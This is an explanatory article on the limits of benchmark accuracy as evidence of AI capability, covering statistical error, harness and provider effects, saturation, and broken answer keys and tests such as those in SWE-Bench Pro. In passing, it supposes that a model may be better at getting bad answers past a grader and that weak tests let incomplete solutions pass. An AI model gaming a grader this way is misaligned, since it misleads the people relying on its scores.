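# Why accuracy on a fixed benchmark is weak evidence of AI capability, and how benchmarks can favour their makers

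## What a benchmark score is and what people conclude from it

A benchmark in artificial intelligence is a set of questions or tasks that many systems attempt under the same marking rules, so that people can compare the systems. Most well-known benchmarks are static, meaning that the questions and the marking stay the same after publication. Most also give one main figure, accuracy, which is the share of questions that a system gets right. AI companies advertise new models with these figures, and Ganhotra (2026) notes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that firms use the same scores to choose their coding tools.

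### From questions to a percentage

A research group might test how good language models (the programs behind chatbots) are at bookkeeping by writing 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each. In one question, a shop pays 12,000 in advance on 1 October for a year's rent, and the model has to choose how much of that belongs in the accounts for the year ending 31 December. The right option is 3,000. Each question is called an item, and the list of right options is the answer key. Whatever marks the answers is called the grader. Here the grader is the answer key, but on other benchmarks it is a set of software tests, a person or a second model.

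Next the group runs a model on the items. It has to decide how to word the instructions, whether to allow a calculator, how long the model's working can be, and how many attempts count. The software, prompts, tools and limits around the model are called the harness, and the same model can score differently in a different harness. The answers are then marked mechanically, with 1 point for a match with the key and 0 for anything else. If the model gets 164 points, its accuracy is 164/200, or 82%.

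The same calculation often appears as an average error. In the notation of Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, a model $f$ has the empirical error

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{|D_e|}\sum_{(x_i,y_i)\in D_e} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

where $D_e$ is the set of test items, $x_i$ an item, $y_i$ its right answer, and $\ell$ the penalty for any gap between the model's answer and the right one. With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the bookkeeping model has an error of 36/200, or 0.18, which is just 1 minus its accuracy. The averaging throws information away. A model that slips on 36 items scattered over the whole test and a model that fails all 36 items about depreciation, and nothing else, both end up with 82%.

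### Why the items have to be unseen

Machine-learning programs learn from examples, and a program can do well on examples it has already seen just by memorising them. Suppose the group had written 1,000 items, released 800 with their answers for developers to train on, and kept back 200 for the test. A program that memorised the 800 answers and otherwise guessed would score 100% on the released items and about 25% on the test. Only the test score indicates how well it would answer new questions.

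This division into a training set and a test set is the core of the method. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt gives the rules in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems): "Anything goes on the training set. Rank models on the test set." Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions for inferring performance on new items from performance on the test items. The test items must be independent of the model, which rules out training on them; they must be drawn independently and at random from a single population of items; and there must be enough of them for the average to settle near its long-run value. Weaker versions of these conditions are sometimes enough. For instance, some reuse of a test set is tolerable if the set is larger.

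The independence condition is hard to check for language models because their developers train them on huge crawls of the web, where published tests also appear. As Hardt remarks, whoever runs the test no longer knows or controls what the model saw beforehand.

### From 200 questions to an accounts department

Hardly anyone cares about the 200 items themselves. A manager who reads "82% on bookkeeping" wants to know whether the model would be useful in the accounts department, and infers this from the score in several steps. Each step rests on its own assumptions, and different criticisms of benchmarks challenge different steps.

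| Claim | What has to hold | Criticism that attacks it |
|---|---|---|
| The model got 82% of these 200 items right | The key is correct and nothing fools the grader | Wrong answer keys; graders that pass bad answers |
| It would get about 82% of all items of this kind | The items are unseen, fairly drawn and numerous enough | Chance; contamination (test items or their answers in the training data); adaptive overfitting (gains from choosing systems by earlier results on the same items) |
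| It is good at bookkeeping | The items represent what bookkeeping demands | Weak construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure |
| It would be useful in an accounts department | Conditions at work resemble those of the test, or somebody has checked the difference | A harness unlike the workplace; tasks, colleagues and costs of error that the test leaves out |

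A company that writes its own test can weaken each of these links, because it picks the items, the grader and the harness, and decides which results to publish.

In its report AI 800-3, NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes two quantities that readers easily confuse. Benchmark accuracy is the share of right answers on the items in the test, and generalized accuracy is the share the model would get right across the wider population of such items. NIST estimated generalized accuracy for 22 leading language models on three benchmarks, using a statistical model that also estimates how hard each item is. This helps readers judge how a model would do on similar items, but it doesn't establish whether those items measure the skill a benchmark is named for, such as bookkeeping.

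Freiesleben and Zezulka, following the educational-testing scholar Michael Kane, compare the inferences to the spans of a bridge, where one failed span can bring down the conclusion however sound the others are. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, adds that the conclusion can fail even when every inference is sound, because the inferences may not connect. In one hypothetical case, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the relevant texts. Separately, lawyers catch 99% of the made-up citations in drafts from a legal-research tool, but the tool overlooks a controlling precedent in a fifth of requests. The benchmark didn't test searching, and the lawyers checked only the citations in the drafts, so a fifth of the finished memos are defective even though both figures are true. A hurried reader who combined the two figures would wrongly expect the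 memos to be reliable.

Even two studies that measure the same thing may not combine. Let $B$ be a system's benchmark score, $D$ the faults in its draft and $Z$ the faults left after human review. Then

$$P(Z \mid B) = \sum_d P(Z \mid D=d, B)\,P(D=d \mid B).$$

A study of how well reviewers catch faults typically estimates $P(Z \mid D)$, which doesn't condition on the benchmark score $B$. Using that estimate in the formula is safe if, among drafts with the same faults, reviewers catch the same amount whatever the score. But the amount might differ considerably. If high-scoring systems produce more fluent errors, reviewers may trust their drafts more and catch fewer faults, and an average catch rate would then overstate how often reviewers catch the faults of top-ranked systems.

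Vendors advertised legal-research tools as free of hallucinations (false or made-up statements) because the tools look things up in proper legal sources. Magesh and colleagues then tested two leading products and found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

### From speech contests to agent tasks

In 1966, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert set a group of students to build a significant part of a visual system in one summer. Promises on that scale were common, and DARPA, the US defence research agency that funded much of the work, had no good way to measure progress. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, credit the solution to Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager with a small budget for speech recognition in 1985. Under his plan, research teams would compete for the highest accuracy on recordings they had not been given before. The winner would get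 the grant, and every team would have to share its methods.

Several problems that people now associate with language models were already present, on a smaller scale, in the first contest, held in March 1987. *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* (Pallett, 1987) records the rules. About half of the recorded speech was for training. The organisers had planned test sets of 1,200 sentences, but processing was so slow that they used only 100, selected by the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST). Teams could not tune their systems to the test sentences, but they could reuse them to show the effect of different methods. Pallett conceded that reuse on this scale "constitutes training on test material". Some of the grammars in the competing systems already fitted the pool of 2,200 sentences from which the test came, and each team could score its results with its own software.

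The contest was still informative. Carnegie Mellon University entered a system of hand-written rules, and BBN entered a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that learns from recordings which sounds and words tend to follow which. The statistical approach, which many linguists had dismissed as dumb engineering, won narrowly. It won clearly a year later, when five more teams competed.

Other branches of AI adopted the practice. David Aha, a graduate student, put a collection of datasets online for anyone to use. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes how ranking algorithms on the test portion of such datasets became central to applied machine learning. The most famous case is ImageNet, a yearly contest that began in 2010, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 classes. *Eval Factsheets* (2025) lists 1.2 million images for development, 50,000 for validation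 (checking a system along the way) and 100,000 for the test. After the first year, the organisers withheld the test answers and marked entries on their own server to discourage tuning to the test, as they explain in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet beat its rivals by about 11 percentage points. The best error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015, and most of the field switched to deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers.

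Language models can attempt almost any task that can be put into words, so the tests of the next period resembled school and university exams. MMLU, the standard one for years, has 14,042 multiple-choice questions. NIST counts GPQA-Diamond and BIG-Bench Hard among the common ones today. Later benchmarks set tasks for agents, which are models that work in many steps with tools. In SWE-bench Verified, an agent receives a report of a real software fault and edits the code, which must then pass a set of software tests. The agent's accuracy is the share of tasks it passes. OpenAI released that benchmark in August 2024 and retired it in February 2026. NIST has returned to something like its 1987 role with a new programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

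### Two complaints and a defence

A common complaint is that a single accuracy figure is weak evidence of what a system can do. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) examines five widely used set-ups for testing agents and finds no assessment of whether the marking captures the intended capability, at least in a form its method could quantify. A score of 82% on any of them therefore does not mean that the agent has 82% of that capability. Scores also depend on the prompt, the surrounding software and the amount of computation, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes often differ from the conditions in real products. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) gives an example from September, when a reader going by the published scores alone might have concluded that Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 was the best model for agentic coding, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 and far ahead of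 Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Marie did not believe it, and complained that companies publish such numbers with very little explanation of how they got them.

The other complaint is that a company can invent a test and then optimise for it. This can happen without any intent to deceive, since people naturally write tests about the things they have been working on. The maker's own model doesn't always score highest, though. Google DeepMind's new Humanity's First Exam measures how often a model gets easy questions right every time, and *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that a rival's model leads with 92.4%.

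Both complaints draw on Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. If buyers start choosing models by the bookkeeping score, developers have a reason to train their models on multiple-choice questions about prepaid rent, and the score rises faster than the skill it once tracked. This can happen without anyone cheating. Nathan Lambert (2026) says in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that AI developers know much more clearly how to raise scores than how to make tests worth raising them on.

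Despite these criticisms, benchmarks have a record of success. The speech contest of 1987 and its sequel settled a dispute that years of argument had not. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), Andrew Gordon Wilson says he thinks that without benchmarks such as ImageNet the field might have taken many more years to accept deep learning, which carried a stigma until a striking result on a familiar test changed people's minds. That can't be tested, but it is hard to name another kind of evidence that would have persuaded people as quickly. Benchmarks have also helped sciences outside computing. John Jumper and Demis Hassabis received a Nobel Prize in 2024 for predicting the structure of proteins, having shown how well their models worked in CASP, a benchmark contest that began in 1994. Hardt accepts nearly all the criticisms but still holds that anyone who thinks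 progress in AI is real must accept that benchmarks have, in some sense, worked. Koch and Peterson agree about the progress but say it had a drawback, because with accuracy as the main measure of success, researchers crowded into ever-larger neural networks and other lines of work faded.

Sanmi Koyejo, in *Compass and certificate*, thinks critics and defenders of benchmarks talk past each other because they want to use the same score for different purposes. A benchmark can serve as a compass for research, where a team changes its model and runs the test again to see whether the change helped. For that purpose the score may be ten points too high, as long as better models still score above worse ones, and rankings do tend to be more reliable than scores. A benchmark used as a certificate has to show that a system is ready for some use, so its score must mean something without comparison to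 other models. Scholars of programme evaluation have called these two uses formative and summative since 1967, but machine-learning researchers mostly don't use the terms.

Koyejo argues that harm arises when a score made to guide research is used to certify a system, as when an MMLU score that helped a laboratory compare two versions of a model is presented as proof that the model is fit for a hospital or a bank. A misleading score can make a research team waste a training run, but if it gets an unready system approved, the harm falls on users who had no say in the measurement. A firm that distrusts the score can run a pilot before it commits. A regulator often cannot, and must also deal with companies that optimise for whatever threshold the rule names. Koyejo writes that the field mostly does not yet know how to certify open-ended systems in real use. NIST invited public comment until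 March 2026 on its draft guidance for automated benchmark tests. Its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, likewise states that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

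## How chance, test conditions and ceilings limit a single accuracy figure

The bookkeeping model got 82% of 200 items right. Had the research group written a different 200 items of the same kind, the same model might well have scored 79% or 85%. Statisticians express this wobble as a standard error, which is roughly the typical distance between a score and the long-run average it estimates. For an accuracy $p$ on $n$ independent items marked right or wrong,

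$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions. The range from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it is then a 95% interval, meaning that ranges calculated this way contain the long-run accuracy in 95% of such tests. A score of 80% on 500 items has a standard error of 1.8 points, so its margin is about 3.5 points. The margin is about 4.2 points for 90% on 198 items and 5.3 points for the bookkeeping model. Because the margin is inversely proportional to $\sqrt{n}$, halving it takes four times as many items.

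These are ordinary sizes for a benchmark. GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, and when the research group Epoch AI ran one model on it with various prompts and settings, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that differences of this size were not statistically significant, and that scores varied by a similar amount when nothing was changed. Agent tests are often smaller. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* page lists 66 tasks, so the score of an agent that passes half of them on a single try has a margin of error of 12 points.

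*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark articles, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. Margins of error help readers judge which differences could be due to chance. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports scores of 65.5% for the winner on a software test and between 40.8% and 45.3% for four rivals, each with a margin of error of a little over 6 points. The winner's lead is too large to be explained by chance, but the order of the four rivals could easily be due to it.

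### Is one model better than another?

People mostly use scores to compare models, and if both models attempted the same items there is a better method than checking whether two intervals overlap. Suppose model A gets 412 of 500 items right and model B gets 400, a lead of 2.4 points. They agree on 440 items: both get 376 right and 64 wrong. Of the other 60, only A gets 36 right and only B gets 24 right. The items on which they agree reveal nothing about which is better, so the comparison rests on the 36 and the 24:

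$$z \approx \frac{36-24}{\sqrt{36+24}} = \frac{12}{7.75} \approx 1.55.$$

The lead is 1.55 standard errors, short of the 1.96 usually required for statistical significance. A fair coin tossed 60 times would split at least as unevenly as 36 to 24 about 15% of the time. A is still more likely to be the better of the two, but this result is too weak to establish that it is.

Pairing the answers made the estimate of the lead much more precise. If the two scores had been treated as unrelated, the lead would have been less than one standard error. Miller calls this gain "free", since models tend to do badly on the same questions and pairing removes that shared difficulty. Pairing requires each model's result on each question, which a table of percentages leaves out.

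Even with pairing, small differences take many questions to detect. Under assumptions that Miller considers reasonable, detecting a 3-point difference four times out of five takes about 969 independent questions. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions and one answer to each, the smallest difference that can be detected that reliably is 13.2 points.

All these formulas assume that the items are independent. If the bookkeeping group had written ten questions about each of twenty shops, a model that misread one shop's ledger could lose five points, and the test would be closer to 20 independent items than 200. Miller corrects for this with a clustered standard error, which adds a term for how much the scores within each group vary together. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correction raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so the ordinary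 formula had understated it by a factor of about three. On MGSM, which asks the same 250 mathematics questions in ten languages, the standard error nearly doubled.

Running the test several times also helps. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so a model may pass an item on one run and fail it on the next. Averaging $K$ answers per item reduces this randomness, but not the error from which items happen to be on the test. Miller shows that if the model's chance of passing an item is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the items, the squared standard error shrinks to $(1+2/K)/3$ of its single-run value. Averaging two answers per item cuts it by a third and averaging four cuts it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

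Treating repeated attempts at the same task as independent makes a score look much more precise than it is. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks, which agents attempt at least five times each. A LessWrong post, *Terminal-Bench leaderboard rankings*, reanalysed 52,104 attempts from the leaderboard and found that treating them as independent would make the uncertainty intervals half as wide as they should be. With attempts grouped by task, 24 of 25 pairs of neighbours on the leaderboard were too close to separate. The leaderboard was still useful for comparing agents further apart, since only 23% of all possible pairs were statistically equivalent in the post's analysis.

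### The same model under different conditions

A standard error accounts for chance but not for the testers' choices, which can change a score much more than chance does.

The format of its answers can lower a model's score. Guessing on GPQA-Diamond earns 25%, yet Epoch AI measured 15% for Yi-34B-Chat, an older model, because the marking program gave credit only for answers written in the form "Answer: B". Newer models rarely have this problem, but the amount of reasoning they may do before answering matters more. *Life After Llama* reports that Meta's first Muse Spark model scored 39.9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a hard academic test, when an outside firm ran it in "thinking" mode. Meta reported 58% in its "contemplating" mode.

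An agent's score also depends on the machine it runs on. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six levels of computing resources and found a 6-point gap between the highest and lowest, according to ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026). Up to about three times the specified resources, the increase mainly prevented crashes unrelated to the agent's ability. Beyond that, it let agents solve problems they had previously failed.

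The evidence on harnesses is mixed. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scores 45.9% on the coding test SWE-bench Pro with a standard harness and 55.4% with Anthropic's own Claude Code. Epoch AI cites differences of up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking on SWE-bench Verified. In *OfficePrism* (2026), a test of office work, the median gap between a model's best and worst scores across five harnesses was 8.6 points.

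But a model's score also changes when the harness stays the same. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a 27-point difference in GPT-4o's score between harnesses, based on only 15 tasks. The model did better on six tasks and worse on two with one harness than with the other, a split that is quite likely to occur by chance.

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, addressed this by comparing harness changes with plain reruns. They ran seven models in three coding harnesses, then repeated many of the runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a median of 13% of tasks changed outcome, whether they swapped the harness or reran the same one. No harness was consistently best, but a few pairings of harness and model showed large effects. The OpenCode harness trailed by 8 to 9 points with one Qwen model, apparently because it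 did not continue answers that hit a length limit, but led another harness by 14 points with a DeepSeek model. Similarly, in *InfoOrgBench* (2026), no harness shifted the score by more than 0.7 points when averaged over models, while the models' scores spanned 27.2 points.

So a harness gap from one pair of runs is poor evidence that the harness is good, but a ranking of models made in one harness may not survive in another. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, put numbers on the second problem. They define the reliability of a model ranking as

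$$\frac{M}{M + \dfrac{I}{n} + \dfrac{H}{h} + \dfrac{E}{nh}},$$

where $n$ is the number of items and $h$ the number of harnesses. $M$ is the variance due to lasting differences between models, $I$ the variance from models suiting particular items, $H$ the variance from models suiting particular harnesses, and $E$ what is left over. More items shrink the terms that contain $n$, but $H/h$ stays put. If models differ as much in how well they suit a harness as in underlying ability, and the testers use two harnesses, reliability can never exceed $1/(1+\tfrac12)$, or 0.67, even with a million items.

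Hardy and colleagues found that the agent benchmarks they studied ranked fixed combinations of model and harness with reliabilities of 0.94 to 0.99, but ranked the models themselves with reliabilities of only 0.15 to 0.84. Adding unlimited tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10. An agent leaderboard is therefore much more trustworthy for a buyer who will use exactly the tested combination than for someone who wants to know which model is better in general.

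### The company that serves the model

Testers usually reach a model over the internet through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. When a model's weights are public, many companies offer API access to it, and in principle they all serve the same model.

Epoch AI ran several such models on GPQA-Diamond through different providers, four times each. It compared 15 providers for GLM-4.6. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that the model scored about 80% through Together and Fireworks, but below 40% through Mancer and AtlasCloud. A reader who saw only the lower scores would think GLM-4.6 was a far weaker model.

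The low scores came largely from faults in the service. Some providers refused requests because too many were arriving. Others sent back empty or cut-off answers, or allowed shorter answers than they advertised. Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and then marked it wrong. It does not normally do this for its published scores, so the experiment shows how wrong a careless tester's results could be. Fireworks did well when Epoch AI contacted it directly but returned errors and cut-off answers through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. Newer models fared worse than established ones, which is a problem because people most want independent scores in the days after a release.

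The interface can affect a score even when the service works. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported that scores on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, differed by 23 points between its own API implementation and the standard interface that most testing software uses.

### Four launches in one week

In early September 2026, four companies released models within days of one another and published scores on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark. Marie collected the figures: 67.4% for Anthropic's Fable 5.1, 73.7% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, 75.4% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 and 74.1% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Nobody had run the four models in one experiment, so the scores don't reliably rank them.

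Chance alone would make the ranking doubtful. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that DeepSWE has 113 problems, so Meta's lead over OpenAI is about one and a half problems. With one attempt at each problem, a score near 75% has a margin of error of 8 points, which is as large as the gap between first and last place.

The test conditions also differed. TechRepublic's *Meta Says Muse Spark 1.3 Beats GPT-5.6 Sol at Coding* points out that Meta's 75.4% came from a "max reasoning" setting that customers could not use because Meta was holding it back for safety testing. Companies also took rivals' scores from other sources. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that it generally takes other developers' figures from those developers' own publications or from public leaderboards. Marie sees nothing wrong with quoting a published score if the test conditions match. The comparison becomes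 a problem when a company tunes the set-up for its new model but uses a competitor's result from an old run or one with less generous settings.

The same model can score very differently under different test conditions. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Anthropic reported 26.9% for its Opus 5 and 19.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* page lists the same two models at 50.3% and 46.7%. Both companies put Opus 5 ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, but a buyer who compared Anthropic's 26.9% for Opus 5 with Meta's 49.6% for Muse Spark would conclude that Meta's model was almost twice as good, when Meta's own table has it slightly behind. Marking rules can change a score as much. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether agents can operate a computer, Meta reports that Opus 5 scored 68.3% with credit for partly finished tasks and 31.4% without.

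Simpler tests give less room for this. Epoch AI compared the GPQA-Diamond scores published for eight leading models from 2023 to 2025 with its own runs and found no significant difference for any of them. The largest gap was 2.8 points. The standard errors were 2 to 3 points, so the comparison could have missed a modest exaggeration, but it would have detected gaps similar to those on AutomationBench.

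A benchmark's tasks can also change while its name stays the same. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Agents' scores rose by up to 12 points, though their order hardly changed. Terminal-Bench now changes the first digit of its version number when old scores no longer count and testers must run the agents again.

### When the best models bunch together

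As models improve, more items become too easy to distinguish between them. If every leading model gets the same 450 items right on a 500-item test and the same 25 wrong, perhaps because the answer key is faulty, their ranking depends only on the remaining 25 items, and the test's size is misleading.

Gaps between high scores are hard to confirm for the same reason. If one model makes ten mistakes on 500 items and another makes five, the second has half the error rate, 1% rather than 2%. Even in the clearest case, where the second model corrects five of the first's mistakes and adds none, a split that one-sided would arise by chance one time in sixteen if the models were equally good, as often as five tosses of a fair coin all land the same way.

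A benchmark in this state is saturated. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and approaching the highest score that seems attainable. If the scores are indistinguishable but low, the paper calls this stagnation, since a better kind of model may still pull ahead. Human performance is not part of the definition, so a benchmark on which all the models beat people is not saturated if their scores still differ clearly.

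To measure saturation, Akhtar and colleagues take the best score $s_1$ and the fifth-best $s_5$ and divide the gap by its standard error:

$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1(1-s_1)}{n_{\text{eff}}} + \dfrac{s_5(1-s_5)}{n_{\text{eff}}}}}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}.$$

The index $S$ is near 1 when the five models are indistinguishable and near 0 when they are clearly separated. In the paper, a value of at least 0.7 counts as high and at least 0.9 as very high. Of 60 language benchmarks, 29 had high or very high values, including 14 that were very high.

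That count depends heavily on how $n_{\text{eff}}$ is set. To keep a few huge benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of the number of items, so a 500-item test counts as if it had about 22. If the best model scores 92% on such a test and the fifth 88%, the index is 0.82, which is high, but it falls to 0.01 when the formula uses all 500 items. When Akhtar and colleagues reran their analysis with the full number of items, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category. The others must have moved to less saturated categories, because a larger $n_{\text{eff}}$ can only lower the index. The ranking of the benchmarks changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92 between the two versions. The study is therefore better evidence about which benchmarks are most saturated than about how many are saturated.

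Its explanations for saturation need the same caution. Age and test size were the most consistent predictors. Larger tests had lower saturation indices, but this follows partly from the formula, because more items mean a smaller standard error. Older benchmarks were more often saturated (54.5% of those over five years old, against 42.9% of those under two), but that trend was not statistically significant on its own. Keeping the test items private made no visible difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private.

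A sound test may be saturated because every leading model has mastered the task. It can still be used to identify a model that has not, but it no longer helps in choosing among the best. Terminal-Bench's maintainers therefore remove any task that all the latest models solve five times out of five.

### Two models with the same score

An average doesn't show whether a model's mistakes are scattered or all on one topic, how reliable the model is, or how much it costs to run. For example, two invented agents, Alder and Birch, could each attempt 100 bookkeeping tasks five times and pass 80% of their attempts, yet differ in reliability and cost.

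| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over all attempts | 80% | 80% |
| Where it fails | The same 20 tasks every time, all about depreciation | Any task, one time in five |
| Tasks passed on all five attempts | 80 | About 33 |
| Tasks passed at least once | 80 | Nearly 100 |
| What a failure looks like | A blank entry with a warning | A plausible wrong figure |
| Cost per attempt | $0.40 | $0.10 |

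A firm that rents all its equipment has no depreciation to record, so it would find Alder almost perfect. If it let Birch post entries unattended, a fifth of them would be wrong, and nothing would show which ones. But when mistakes show up at once, for example because the books don't balance, Birch is the better choice. It can complete almost every task within five attempts, for at most $0.50 a task, while Alder will fail at depreciation however much a firm spends.

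Real scores hide similar differences. After Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Fable 5 and re-released it, its average on Mercor's software test fell by about 11 points. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back* shows that the model lost only 2 points on building and connecting systems, but fell from 69.67% to 50.33% on diagnosing faults from a running system's records. On one of Snorkel AI's coding leaderboards, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 both have a solve rate of 27.55% at the same effort setting, but Opus 5.5 costs $4.17 per unit of work and Fable 5.1 costs $7.91. At medium effort, Opus 5.5 scored 29.59% for $0.99.

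## Wrong answer keys and graders that can be fooled

Suppose the answer key to the bookkeeping test mistakenly gave 9,000 instead of 3,000 for the question about prepaid rent. A model that calculated correctly would lose a point, while one that confused the rent already used with the rent not yet used would gain one. Any grader can reject a correct answer or accept a wrong one, and readers can't detect either error from the final percentage.

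A key for short written answers may reject "a quarter of 12,000" because it lists only "3,000". Software tests run a program on chosen inputs and check the results. They reject a working program if they require a detail that was not in the instructions, and they accept a faulty one if no test runs the faulty part. A second model used as a judge handles differences in wording better, but it may pass a confident wrong answer or fail a right one that it cannot follow.

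If a model truly solves a share $a$ of the items, and the grader rejects a share $r$ of good answers and accepts a share $s$ of bad ones, the reported accuracy is

$$p = a(1-r) + (1-a)s.$$

With $r$ at 5% and $s$ at 30%, a model that solves 80% of the items scores 82%, so the errors nearly cancel. But the same grader gives 95% to a model that solves everything and 62.5% to one that solves half. It also shrinks the gap between any two models by the factor $1-r-s$, here 0.65, so a true lead of 10 points becomes 6.5. The better model still scores higher if $r$ and $s$ are the same for both, but they aren't the same if one model is better at getting bad answers past the grader.

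### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

In SWE-Bench Pro, agents modify real software, and hidden tests check the result. Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers, released it as a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. According to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the public set has 731 tasks in four programming languages. The best pass rate on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

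OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported in July 2026 that about 30% of those tasks were broken. An automated filter checked each task's instructions, tests and attempts by models, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. OpenAI then had these reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents investigated each task several times, and could open the software, run the tests and study how models had failed. A researcher then made the final judgment, finding 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five experienced software engineers looked at each flagged task and formed their own view before they saw the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

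OpenAI sorted the faults into four kinds. Overly strict tests require a particular implementation that the task doesn't specify, so working solutions fail. Underspecified prompts leave out requirements that the hidden tests check and that nobody could reasonably guess. Misleading prompts point towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example in which the description specified one space but the hidden test expected two. Low-coverage tests are the only fault of the four that makes grading too lenient, because they check too little and let incomplete solutions pass.

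Most of this arises because Scale AI took the tasks from the histories of real projects, where a programmer writes tests to check one specific change after a long discussion with colleagues. Such tests were never meant to accept every valid solution by someone who had not followed the discussion.

The 30% figure is rough. Nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag, so the real share could be higher. But the engineers saw only flagged tasks, so we don't know how often they would have called an ordinary task broken. OpenAI also competes on this benchmark. It withdrew its earlier recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro when it released the audit, and the timing of the withdrawal is disputed. Still, the two reviews found a problem of roughly the same size, and others can easily check the kinds of fault they describe.

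### What 80.3% can mean

A score on a partly broken test still limits what the model's pass rate on the sound tasks could be. Let $b$ be the share of broken tasks, $p$ the reported score and $q$ the pass rate on the sound tasks. A pass or a failure on a broken task counts for nothing here, so $q$ is lowest if the model passed every broken task and highest if it passed as few of them as possible:

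$$\max\left(0,\frac{p-b}{1-b}\right) \;\le\; q \;\le\; \min\left(1,\frac{p}{1-b}\right).$$

If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scored 80.3% could have passed anywhere from about 72% to 100% of the sound ones. It passed 587 of the 731 tasks, of which about 219 are broken and 512 are sound. If it passed all 219 broken tasks, its other 368 passes cover 72% of the sound tasks. But it could also have passed all 512 sound tasks and 75 broken ones. The lower limit is 73% with the agents' count of 200 broken tasks, and 70% with the engineers' count of 249.

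The calculation also shows that at least 75 passes were on tasks that OpenAI would call broken. Some may be incomplete solutions that passed because the tests were weak. Others may be good solutions from a model that guessed the missing detail or had seen the original solution before.

These are extreme cases, and the truth probably lies well between them. But the range is wider than most differences between leading models. If one model scores 80% and another 75%, the gap is about 37 tasks, and all of them could be broken. Broken tasks are much less able to explain large changes. The earlier best score of 23.3% corresponds to at most 33% on the sound tasks, so the best pass rate on those tasks must have risen by at least 38 points in eight months.

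### Errors in Humanity's Last Exam

Exam writers can also get the answers wrong. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 public questions at the edge of expert knowledge. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) lists it among the 15 benchmarks that AI companies highlighted most in their 2025 model releases. Its makers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, describe how they built it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Nearly 1,000 contributors competed for a $500,000 prize pool. Each question first went to several leading models, and it advanced only if they failed. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed this test. Reviewers with graduate degrees then narrowed them down.

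A filter of this kind lets wrong answer keys through more easily than right ones. Suppose contributors send in 1,000 questions, 50 of them with a wrong key, and the models can solve 80% of the rest. The filter removes the 760 sound questions the models solve and keeps the other 190. It also keeps nearly all of the 50 faulty ones, because a correct answer doesn't match the wrong key and is marked as a failure. Faulty questions rise from 5% of the total to about 21%, and only the human reviewers are left to catch them.

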